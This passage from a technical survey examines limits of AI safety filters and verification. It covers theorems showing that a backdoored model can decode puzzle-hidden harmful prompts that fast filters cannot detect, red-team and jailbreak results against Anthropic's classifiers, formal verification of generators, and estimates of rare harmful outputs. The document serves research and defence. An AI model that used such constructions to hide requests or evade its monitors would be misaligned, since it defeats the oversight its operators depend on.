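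*For every language model M and every sufficiently varied source G of harmless prompts, there exist a model M′ and a source G′ of harmful prompts such that no fast filter can tell the prompts from G′ apart from those from G.*

M′ responds to a prompt from G′ as M would to an openly harmful request. On prompts from G, it almost always behaves exactly like M.

M′ is fixed before the filter is chosen, so a single M′ defeats every fast filter, even one whose designer knows exactly how M′ works. But the theorem proves only that such an M′ exists. It doesn't show that every model, or any model now in use, has harmful prompts that fast filters can't recognize.

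The proof treats G as a language model that uses random numbers to choose its words. G′ works the same way, but replaces the random numbers with a puzzle that contains a harmful request. The puzzle looks random to anyone without the time to solve it, so prompts from G′ look like ordinary prompts from G. M′ has an extra routine that recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it and answers the request. If a fast filter could separate the two kinds of prompt, someone could use it to tell puzzles from random numbers quickly, which the proof assumes is impossible.

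A fast filter that accepts 99% of the prompts from G must therefore accept nearly 99% of those from G′. It could block the harmful prompts only by refusing most of the harmless ones too. The prompts from G must be varied because hiding a puzzle takes many random numbers. The theorem does not apply to a service that accepts only a short list of fixed requests, and its operator could test each one.

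### Which systems the theorem covers

A filter with as much computing power as M′ could solve the puzzle itself. Ball and colleagues reply that there would then be no clear reason to trust the filter more than the model, or not to use the filter in the model's place. They also prove two variants that hold even against filters more powerful than the model. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the model has a private key and publishes a matching public one. Both require a model that cooperates with attackers, so they describe a deliberate backdoor more than a weakness in filtering.

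The main theorem needs no secret arrangement, but M′ is still an artificial model, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. In the formal proof, M′ contains a list of harmful requests, and the puzzle hides just enough information to pick one. Ball and colleagues argue that an outside organization that can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every possible model, so a single counterexample is enough. That is a good argument about regulators, and they conclude that auditors should have access to the weights. The argument is weaker for a developer filtering prompts to its own model, because the filter has to work for only that model, and the developer knows how it built the model.

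They also note that weaknesses that looked artificial have later caused real damage, such as the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. This is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't extend the proof to ordinary models. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem by saying the results hold for any filter-based system.

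Rewriting prompts instead of refusing them doesn't necessarily help. Another of the theorems concerns filters that may edit a prompt as long as they preserve its meaning. If someone can mark a text in a way that survives such edits, a model that shares a secret key with the attacker can recognize the mark in the edited prompt and respond harmfully.

### Filters on finished outputs

The main theorem covers only filters on prompts. A generator followed by an output filter never returns anything the filter rejects, although the filter can be wrong and users may be able to bypass it. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) adds that the operator needs one fixed reply that the filter accepts, which the system returns whenever the filter rejects the model's output.

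Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters concerns harm that is hard to judge. For every model M, they construct a model M′ and a new measure of harm. The outputs of M′ are harmful by that measure, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from outputs of M, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof again uses a time-lock puzzle, this time hidden in the output. Solving the puzzle takes more computation than the filter has, and the harm appears only once the puzzle is solved. The measure represents what eventually happens in the world, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it.

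The proof of this theorem constructs the measure of harm as well as the model, so the result is further from practice than the theorem about prompts. As Ball and colleagues say, an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognize. The theorem matters more for outputs whose effects are hard to foresee, such as their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

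Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that developers must spend at least as many resources on safety as on capability. The theorems don't establish that for ordinary models. They show that no filter that uses little compute can work for every model, but a developer needs to know how well a filter works for a particular model.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements for deployed models. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works for most forbidden questions in a subject. One classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer. According to *Exstill* (2026), the updated system reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by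 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in this design. Some harmful requests passed the input classifier and often became recognizable only when the model began to answer. Some answers looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Attacks that exploited these weaknesses also made the model less useful. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%.

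Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried a single classifier that checks the prompt, then checks the prompt and answer together as the model writes. Paid testers attacked this system and several others with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight. The table shows costs relative to the first system.

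| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| The same in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The second system, which judged prompt and answer together, had half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the first, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance would give the second one two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The second system also used a larger model to read the answers and protected a different version of Claude, so the comparison doesn't show how much seeing both texts helped.

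None of the four systems screens inputs alone, so these figures don't show how much worse screening only inputs would be. A small test by Ball and colleagues, using 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, gives some indication. Llama Guard 2 let 34% of the prompts through. When it also checked the answers of three models fine-tuned to comply, 20% to 23% got past both checks. For another filter, ShieldGemma, the share fell from 79% to between 66% and 71%. The test didn't measure whether the answers that got through were harmful, so some may have been harmless.

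The production system starts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors while the model writes. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Anthropic reports that the system adds about 1% more computation. The system is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which is about specially constructed models. The probe also differs from the weak external filters in the theorem because it uses the results of the model's own computation. If a model had to decode a hidden request before answering it, traces of the decoded request might appear in those vectors, although there is no guarantee that a probe would recognize them.

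OpenAI also screens outputs. According to *Exstill*, a fast classifier first looks for biological topics in conversations with GPT-5's thinking models, and a reasoning model then decides whether users may see the response.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on Anthropic's production system and found no universal jailbreak. They had found none for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the paid program later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

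## Computing every output a generator can produce from a bounded set of inputs

The certificate for erase-and-check doesn't cover the generator. A proof for the whole system must also show that g(c, z) stays outside the unsafe set U for all allowed text vectors c and noise arrays z. There are far too many of these inputs to test one at a time. Neural network verification instead passes a set of inputs through the network at once and computes a set guaranteed to contain every output those inputs can produce.

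The computed set is usually an over-approximation, meaning it contains every output the network can produce from the allowed inputs and some that it can't. If this set doesn't overlap the unsafe set U, no allowed input leads to an unsafe output. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only outputs the network can't produce.

### A range for every number

Interval propagation, the simplest method, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network and updates the limits at each operation. Take a network with one input and two hidden units,

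y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where x lies in [−1, 1]. One of the two terms is always zero, so y is the distance of x from zero and its true range is [0, 1]. Interval propagation puts ReLU(x) in [0, 1]. Since −x also lies in [−1, 1], it puts ReLU(−x) in [0, 1] too, and adding the two ranges gives [0, 2]. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same x.

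Suppose outputs above 1.5 are unsafe. The range [0, 2] includes unsafe values, so interval propagation can't prove the network safe. The proof succeeds if the verifier splits the input range at zero. For x in [0, 1], the second term is zero and y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], the first term is zero and y also lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover every allowed input, so no output exceeds 1.

In a deep network, such errors multiply. Suppose one layer computes a + b and a − b from two numbers in [−1, 1], and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of the results. Together the layers return a and b unchanged, but interval propagation gives [−2, 2] for both, twice as wide as the true range. After ten such pairs of layers, the computed ranges are 1,024 times too wide.

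### Linear bounds

The leading verifiers keep track of how each number depends on the input. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe the standard method, CROWN, which encloses each nonlinear unit between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input t lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the lines are

αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l) / (u − l),

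where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until the bound depends only on the network's input.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, so y ≤ 1. Linear bounds therefore prove this network safe without a split.

The lower bound depends on the slopes. With slope α for the first ReLU and β for the second, y is at least (α − β)x. Equal slopes give 0, which is the true minimum, but α = 1 and β = 0 give only −1. CROWN picks the slopes by a fixed rule, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient steps to tighten the bound. Any slopes in the allowed range give a valid bound, though a poor choice can make it too loose for the proof to succeed.

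Luna and the other leading tools compute with limited-precision floating-point numbers, and as LeCates and Wu note, their guarantees hold only up to rounding errors. Rounding can therefore invalidate a guarantee, at least in principle.

### Branch and bound

Linear bounds can also be too loose. Consider

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5),

again with x in [−1, 1]. The output rises with x and then levels off at 0.5. Suppose outputs above 0.6 are unsafe. The best upper bound from the lines above is 0.75, so the proof fails.

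A verifier can now split on the sign of x, the first ReLU's input. If x is negative, both ReLUs return zero, so y is zero. If x is zero or more, the first ReLU returns x and the second returns at least x − 0.5, so y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both cases are safe, which completes the proof.

This procedure is called branch and bound, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The verifier computes a bound for the whole problem and stops if that bound settles it. Otherwise it picks a ReLU, creates one subproblem for each sign of its input, and treats each subproblem the same way. The proof is complete when the bounds settle the last subproblem on every branch. The paper's own method skips some intermediate subproblems, because the bounds nearly always improve as a branch gets deeper. On 500 problems with small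 image classifiers, this cut the average time by 17% to 30%.

Even with savings of that size, a hundred ReLUs whose inputs can have either sign allow 2^100 combinations of signs in the worst case, or about 10^30. A network made only of linear layers and ReLUs is linear within each combination, so a verifier that worked through them all would have the exact reachable set. That set would settle whether the network can produce an unsafe output, because any overlap with the unsafe set U would contain only outputs the network really produces. Over-approximation saves time but gives up some of that certainty.

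### Working backward from unsafe outputs

A developer designing an input block may prefer to start from the set of unsafe outputs, U, and work out which inputs lead to them. These inputs form the preimage of U. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVPROP, a method that computes a set guaranteed to contain the preimage. INVPROP requires a bounded set of possible inputs and a description of U by linear inequalities.

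INVPROP computes a limit on how far the unsafe inputs extend in a given direction, then combines the limits for many directions. Return to the first example, now with outputs of 1.5 or more as the unsafe set. To find a lower limit on the unsafe values of x, the method picks a number γ ≥ 0 and bounds the minimum of

x + γ(1.5 − y)

over all x in [−1, 1]. For an unsafe input, the term with γ is zero or negative, so the expression is no larger than x itself. Its minimum is therefore a valid lower limit on every unsafe x. Because y is at most 1, the minimum is at least −1 + 0.5γ, which exceeds 1 once γ is above 4. An unsafe x would have to be greater than 1, which isn't allowed, so the preimage is empty and the network is safe.

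The answer is less useful if outputs of 0.75 or more are unsafe, because the preimage then consists of two pieces, [−1, −0.75] and [0.75, 1]. Limits on how far a set extends in each direction can only produce a convex set, which contains every point between any two of its members. The smallest convex set containing both pieces is the whole interval [−1, 1], so a developer who blocked it would block every input. Splitting the interval at zero separates the pieces, which is why Kotha and colleagues combine INVPROP with branch and bound.

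Kotha and colleagues mainly apply INVPROP to a moving object that a small network steers around an obstacle. The unsafe outputs are the positions inside the obstacle, and the preimage contains the states from which the object would hit the obstacle one step later. On one such benchmark, INVPROP's sets were more than 2,500 times tighter than those of earlier work and took less than half the time to compute. The output constraint also helps in ordinary verification, because the verifier only has to consider inputs that could violate the property. With this constraint added, Kotha and colleagues proved more properties than the previous best tool on several benchmarks, including one with a network of 167,000 neurons.

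In principle, an input block could refuse every embedding in the computed set. It would also refuse some harmless requests, but everything it let through would be provably safe. For an image generator, the block would have to refuse an embedding if any allowed noise could turn it into an unsafe picture. If the system accepts unlimited noise, the surjectivity theorem implies that the block would have to refuse every embedding.

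### Faces along a line

Early work on verifying generators avoided large input sets by considering only inputs along a single line. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) studied autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short vector and expand it again. Their networks turned vectors of 32 or 64 numbers into portraits of 64 by 64 pixels. Moving in a straight line from one vector to another gradually changes the face, for example by turning the head. A second network detects 40 attributes, such as baldness or a mustache. The decoder that draws the picture has 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector has 24,676, nearly 100,000 in total.

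The verifier, ApproxLine, follows the line through both networks. Each linear layer keeps a straight segment straight. A ReLU bends a segment wherever one of its coordinates crosses zero, so the line becomes a chain of more and more segments. Tracking every segment gives the exact result but can exhaust the computer's memory. ApproxLine keeps the longer segments and replaces groups of short neighboring ones with boxes, which it handles by interval propagation.

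It also records what share of the original line each piece represents. If a box covers 60% of the line and the detector finds the attribute everywhere in that box, then the detector finds the attribute in at least 60% of the pictures. This bound is proved, whereas testing random points would give only an estimate with a margin of error.

For 100 pairs of celebrities with matching attributes, Mirman and colleagues bounded the share of the line between each pair on which the attributes stayed the same. On average, the upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002, and the computation took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory, and random sampling often failed to reach comparable precision within a minute.

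ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same along the entire line that turned a head from one side to the other. When the line added a mustache to a face, 30 attributes provably stayed the same, including "bald" and "young". "No beard" kept its value on between 83.522% and 83.528% of that line.

Methods based on convex sets proved nothing in these comparisons. Any convex set that contains the generated portraits, however tight, also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of any two of them. This average looks like a double exposure, which the decoder never produces, but the verifier still has to allow for whatever the detector might return on it. The problem is smaller if the verifier cuts the line into short pieces and encloses each one separately, because the pictures within a piece are similar.

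The restriction to lines matters more for a safety guarantee. A line has no volume in a 32-dimensional space, and an attacker who can choose the vector has no reason to stay on it. ApproxLine's results show that a verifier can handle a generator of this size, but each proof covers only a vanishingly small part of what the generator can produce.

### The scale of verification in 2026

The best evidence of current limits comes from an annual competition. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tools must prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled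 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code.

The table gives the winner's results on six sets of tasks that bear on generators, transformers and filters.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator and distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| Image generator and aircraft controller | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 60 |
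| Image generator and digit classifier | Under 1 million | 792 | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Small transformer classifiers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Text filters | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |

The generators in the first row are far larger than ApproxLine's, and some of them are transformers. They generate images of the view from a car, with another vehicle at a requested distance. Their five inputs are the distance and four noise values, each limited to a small range. The tool must prove that a second network, given the image, estimates a distance close to the requested one. The 21 tasks had a total time limit of six hours, or about 17 minutes each on average, and a developer with more time and hardware could probably prove more.

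In most of the networks with many inputs, those inputs may vary only within tight limits. For the small transformers, each pixel may change by at most 1/255 of its range. In the third row, most of the 792 inputs are pixels of a picture that stays the same throughout a task.

Transformers remain difficult to verify even at much smaller sizes. The classifiers in the fifth row have two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalization with a simpler operation to make verification easier. Even so, the winner proved only 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining tasks may not expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof. *ZonoGPT* (2026), which Ladner and colleagues cite, works toward verifying large GPT models.

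The text filters come closest to an input block. Researchers took sentences that a filter should recognize, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and wrote several paraphrases of each. They then drew the smallest box around the embeddings of those paraphrases and checked whether the filter was right everywhere inside it. The filter was wrong somewhere inside 662 of the 1,080 boxes (61%), even though training had included a search for mistakes within these boxes. These mistakes occur at embeddings that may not correspond to any sentence.

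Verifiers are software too, and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect, in some cases because a counterexample was missing or invalid. The winner had one incorrect answer. SobolBox, which declares a property true when an extensive search of sample inputs finds no violation, had two on the 21 car-view generator tasks. The organizers would like each tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

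Ladner and colleagues do not describe any of the benchmarks as a diffusion model. Stable Diffusion's denoiser has about 13 times as many parameters as the largest car-view generator, but the number of inputs is the greater obstacle. Splitting each input's range in half turns a problem with five inputs into 32 smaller problems, but would turn one with Stable Diffusion's 16,384 noise values into 2^16384, a number with more than 4,900 digits. Splitting on ReLUs avoids this growth, but its worst case is also exponential.

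### A planner too large to verify

Diffusion models also plan robot movements, where a mistake can cause a collision. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, judge direct verification of such planners intractable because they often contain millions of neurons, and put the practical limit at a few hundred. Verifiers in the competition handled much larger networks, but those networks run only once. A network that controls a robot runs again at every step, and any looseness in the bounds at one step carries over to the next.

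If each step made the computed range 20% wider than it should be, and the excess carried over in full, the range would be about 9,100 times too wide after 50 steps. In one test, Nath and colleagues tried to verify a planner with three hidden layers of 256 units, and the computed set grew without limit although the actual paths stayed within a small region. A diffusion sampler that runs its denoiser 50 times in a row has the same structure.

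The researchers leave the planner unverified. They ask it for a plan, hold that plan fixed, and have a second network steer the robot along it. This tracking controller has at most 100 neurons, and in most of the experiments it had two hidden layers of eight neurons each. The verifier treats all 100 steps as one computation, which gives tighter bounds than computing a new enclosure after each step. For every step, it computes a box that contains the robot's position and speed for all allowed starting points and all disturbances up to a stated size. If every box avoids the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal, the researchers add the plan to a library. Otherwise they discard it and ask for another.

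When the robot later needs to move, the planner proposes a new plan, and the robot follows the most similar plan in the library. A larger library therefore preserves more of the planner's behavior.

For a simulated quadcopter moving in two dimensions, 78.5% of 126 plans from a diffusion model were safe when the quadcopter simply executed them. With the tracking controller but no verification, 94.4% were safe. Restricting the quadcopter to verified plans raised this to 100% for the chosen starting region. Plans from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that reads text and images, were safe in 16% of 50 trials when a simulated wheeled robot tracked them without verification. The proofs took one to two minutes for the simpler robots and about 36 minutes for a quadcopter with 12 state variables.

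Nath and colleagues also compare verification with testing. In one scenario, a million random simulations produced seven collisions, so a tester who ran only 10,000 would most likely have seen none. The computed set overlapped the obstacle, which Nath and colleagues treat as proof that a collision is possible. The overlap was a justified warning, but the proof comes from the seven simulated collisions, because the computed set is an over-approximation and can overlap an obstacle that the robot never hits.

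The guarantee comes from replacing the planner's proposed plan with one already verified. This works for robots because many plans serve the same purpose, and a quadcopter that takes a slightly different route still reaches its destination. An image service that answered every request with the closest picture from an approved library would be safe, but it could not generate new images. The proof also relies on a model of how the robot moves and a limit on outside disturbances, and it fails if either is wrong.

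### No formula for an unsafe image

For the quadcopter, "unsafe" means that its position lies inside a known obstacle, which a computer can check with a few inequalities. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out that behaving "as desired" is ambiguous until somebody writes the requirement in a formal language. Their example is an office robot that must keep visiting two offices, eventually visit the break room, and never enter the conference room while it is occupied. Logic can express how these conditions combine over time, but it takes the basic observations, such as whether the conference room is occupied, as given.

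For an image generator, the basic observation is hard to define, so a trained classifier usually has to stand in for a definition. Suppose the classifier D scores each picture, and U contains all pictures that score above some threshold. A verifier can then treat the generator and the classifier as one network and try to prove that D(g(c, z)) never exceeds the threshold. The tests of faces and car views both work this way.

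A proof of this kind can succeed for an unsafe generator if the classifier D misses some unsafe pictures, and it can fail for a safe generator if D flags some harmless ones. These errors matter more in a proof than in ordinary use because a single exception makes a claim about every input false. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time on typical pictures may still be wrong somewhere in the huge set that a verifier has to consider. Even on typical pictures, the two detectors that Ziv and Sharif compared disagreed widely.

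Mirman and colleagues acknowledge that one can trust the detector and test the generator, trust the generator and test the detector, or trust neither and test only whether they agree. Similarly, each of the 12 counterexamples for the car-view generators is an input for which the estimated distance is wrong, but either network could have caused the error.

Verifying the classifier first doesn't solve the problem, because that proof would also need a definition of an unsafe picture. A developer could choose a narrower property that can be written as a formula, such as never producing a close copy of one particular photograph or, for a language model, an exact string of words. These proofs would be meaningful but easy to get around, since a slightly different pose or a paraphrase would fall outside the definition.

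### Bounds for a blocked image generator

Suppose a developer accepts some classifier as the definition of U and controls the whole system, including its sampler and number of steps. A proof would then need:

- a bounded set that contains every text embedding the block can pass on;
- a bounded set that contains every noise array the system can use;
- a sound bound on the result of every sampling step, the image decoder and the classifier.

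A single box large enough for the embeddings of all ordinary prompts would probably also contain those of forbidden ones, so there would be no proof for the verifier to find. Drawing many small boxes around permitted requests and blocking everything outside them would be more promising. The text filters in the competition use such boxes, but even these small boxes often contain an error.

The noise poses a similar problem. Clipping every noise value to [−5, 5] would alter fewer than 1% of the arrays the system draws, so users would hardly notice. But the recovered noise arrays for forbidden pictures often had ordinary lengths, and many may also lie inside this box. A service could instead offer a short list of seeds. Each seed produces one known array, so the verifier could treat the noise as a constant and let only the embedding vary. With 1,000 seeds, the developer would need 1,000 proofs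 for each box of embeddings, and users would get less variety.

The bound through the sampler is the least developed part. The denoiser's attention layers multiply keys by queries, and both depend on uncertain inputs. Interval bounds lose information on products, as they do on sums. For x in [−1, 1], interval propagation that treats the two factors of x · x as unrelated gives [−1, 1], although a square is never negative. Luna's current list of supported operations doesn't include such products or the exponential weights that attention uses. α,β-CROWN handles both, but on the competition's small transformers it left more than a third of the properties unproved, even though each involved only a single pass through two or three layers. A proof for Stable Diffusion with 50 steps would have to keep the bounds useful through 50 passes of the full denoiser.

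## Bounding how likely unsafe outputs are

A developer who can't prove that a generator never produces unsafe outputs may still be able to show that it rarely does. The simplest method is to generate many outputs and count the unsafe ones. If each output is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n samples is (1 − p)^n. For 1,500 samples, this chance is 5% if p is 0.2%, and smaller if p is larger. A tester who sees no unsafe output in 1,500 samples can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 0.2%.

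For n samples, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million samples. The limit applies only to the prompts the tester used, the noise the system drew and the detector that judged the outputs. An attacker who picks the prompt or the noise is not sampling from the same distribution.

### Rare answers from language models

Testing only one answer per prompt can badly understate the risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely token, but 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

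To avoid drawing so many answers, they steer a copy of the model toward harmful ones and correct for the steering. If the original model gives an answer with probability p(y) and the steered copy with probability q(y), each harmful answer from the copy counts as p(y)/q(y). For example, an answer that the copy gives 100 times as often as the original counts as one hundredth. With this correction, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The result is still an estimate, and it will be too low if a small sample misses a harmful answer, which will probably happen when the copy rarely gives an answer that the original gives more often.

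*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes lower bounds on p that involve no sampling error. A model's possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token with a known probability. The search follows branches that seem likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Answers it hasn't found could only increase the total, so the sum is a lower bound on p. In one test on a small Llama model, where "harmful" meant containing a term from a short list, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 5.2%, while the search gave a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷. A lower bound above zero disproves the claim that harmful answers are impossible, but it can't show that they are rare.

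These figures all describe fixed prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without any attempt at an attack, could change the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. An attacker can do more. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for one model, the estimated probability of harm rose from 0.4% for plain requests to 91% for the worst of 18 known jailbreak templates.

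### The cost of forcing a concept

*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) proposes the least-action audit as an alternative to counting for image models. The audit measures how much someone would have to interfere with the denoising process to make an erased concept reappear. In theory, this amount of interference determines the concept's probability exactly.

Let P(E) be the probability that the model's picture shows the concept. Zhu defines the barrier as

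B = −log P(E).

A probability of 1% gives a barrier of 4.6, and a probability of one in a million gives 13.8.

Suppose the sampler adds random noise at every step, and someone also adds a push u_t at step t, measured relative to the size of that noise. Let P be the original distribution of complete denoising paths and Q the distribution with the pushes. The average of ½ Σ‖u_t‖² equals KL(Q‖P), a standard measure of how far Q departs from P.

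If the pushes always lead to the concept, then

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_E) + B,

where P_E is the distribution of the model's own paths that happen to end in the concept. The first term on the right is never negative, so forcing the concept costs at least B. That term is zero when the pushed paths are distributed exactly like the model's own paths to the concept. A theorem that Boué and Dupuis published in 1998 implies that pushes can get as close to this as desired when the steps are very small. The smallest possible cost is therefore the concept's negative log-probability.

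Zhu can't compute this minimum for a real image model, so the audit searches for small pushes that bring the concept back. It runs the erased model with its weights fixed and adjusts one push per denoising step to reduce their total size, adding a penalty as long as the concept is missing from the finished picture. A search against a single detector might produce a picture that scores high without showing the concept. The audit therefore uses the lower of two scores, one from CLIP, which compares the picture with text, and one from DINOv2, which compares it with example pictures.

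### Estimated barriers and measured leaks

Zhu tested the audit on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 18 pairs of a concept and an erasure method. The concepts were nudity and five kinds of object. The methods were ESD, UCE, RECE and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). ESD and UCE edit the denoiser's weights. RECE repeats an edit like UCE's on embeddings that still recover the concept. SLD corrects the denoiser's predictions while it runs. For each pair, Zhu generated 1,500 pictures from ordinary prompts that named the concept and measured the leak rate, which is the share of pictures in which a detector not used in the audit found the concept.

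Higher barriers went with lower leak rates, with a rank correlation of −0.76 (−1 would mean a perfectly reversed order). Zhu also compared methods that had erased the same concept, and in all 18 comparisons the method with the higher barrier leaked less.

The table gives the results for nudity. The fourth column shows the barrier one would calculate from the measured leak rate.

| Method | Estimated barrier | Leak rate, explicit prompts | −log of that rate | Leak rate, other prompts |
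|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 0 | 88.2% | 0.1 | 19.7% |
| SLD | About 0 | 85.5% | 0.2 | 14.1% |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% | 1.8 | 9.9% |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% | 2.3 | 1.9% |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% | 4.3 | 1.4% |

The ranking is right, but the values are far off. If RECE's barrier of 224.5 were a negative log-probability, the probability of nudity would be below 10⁻⁹⁷, yet about one picture in 70 showed it.

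A high estimate can't certify safety, mainly because the search finds a set of pushes that works, but not necessarily the smallest. Each success therefore gives only an upper bound on the minimum amount of pushing needed to bring the concept back. When Zhu let the search run 2.5 times as long, the estimates fell by about 40%. A low estimate does show that a small amount of pushing is enough, but a high one may only mean that the search did badly.

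The link to probability is also looser in practice, because the theory assumes a sampler that adds noise at every step, while the search uses a deterministic one. In a simple example, a number starts at 0, drifts at random for one unit of time and shows the "concept" if it ends above 2. Its final value has a standard Gaussian distribution, so the probability is about 2.3% and the barrier is 3.8. Without the random drift, a steady push of 2 reaches the threshold at a cost of only ½ · 2² = 2. The cost found by a noiseless search can therefore be below the true barrier as well as far above it.

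Zhu acknowledges that the magnitudes are unreliable and writes that "every claim in this paper is a rank claim".

### How much the rankings establish

The 18 correct comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because 11 of them involve SLD, which had a barrier near zero and barely reduced the leaks. Only seven compare methods that edit the weights. Random orderings would get all seven right about once in 96 tries, so the result is probably not luck, but the sample is small. The distance between the original and edited weights is much easier to compute and did almost as well in a similar test (18 of 19 comparisons, against 18 of 18 for the barrier). But computing it requires the original weights, and it is always zero for methods like SLD that don't change them.

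Barriers are also hard to compare between concepts. Gas pumps erased with UCE and parachutes erased with RECE had nearly equal estimated barriers (286 and 284), but gas pumps appeared in 26% of the pictures and parachutes in 1.3%.

The leak rates depend heavily on the prompts. SLD's leak rate was 85.5% on the explicit nudity test, which used only four prompts, but 14.1% on 931 less explicit prompts from a standard collection. The rates also depend on the detector. The first nudity detector flagged 9.8% of the ESD pictures, while a second flagged 3.5%.

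Both problems affect the zero counts. RECE produced no golf balls in 1,500 pictures, which supports the limit of about 0.2% for those prompts and that classifier. Zhu also used the audit to repair the UCE model. The paths that the search found, together with pictures that had leaked, gave a set of embeddings to erase in a second edit, after which the nudity detector flagged none of 1,500 new pictures. Another detector still flagged 0.13%. (For comparison, an edit based on random directions left a leak rate of 1.4%.)

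Pushes like the audit's might eventually help measure probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. In a toy diffusion model with two coordinates, Zhu used them to draw rare outcomes more often and corrected the estimate for the pushes, as Angell and colleagues do for language models. This gave an estimated probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ for an event that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples. Zhu hasn't shown that the estimator works on Stable Diffusion.

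Even an exact barrier would apply only to the prompts and noise used to compute it. Zhu found that a text attack could still recover the concept from some erased models with high barriers, and recommends using both kinds of test. The audited models also all use the original text encoder, so the results don't cover input blocks that retrain it, such as SafeText and AdvUnlearn.

### Independence as a training objective

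Zhu audits models after erasure. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCORE, a method meant to build a guarantee into the training. Let C be 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let X be the picture. The goal is to reduce to zero the mutual information I(C; X), which measures how much the picture reveals about C. SCORE trains a second network, the discriminator, to guess C from the picture, and trains the generator to make those guesses fail.

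In tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5, a detector found the erased concept in 0.4% of SCORE's pictures, compared with 15.2% for ESD and 6.1% for UCE. Adversarial prompts succeeded against SCORE 2.3% of the time. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that new paraphrases or combined prompts may still bring back traces of an erased concept.

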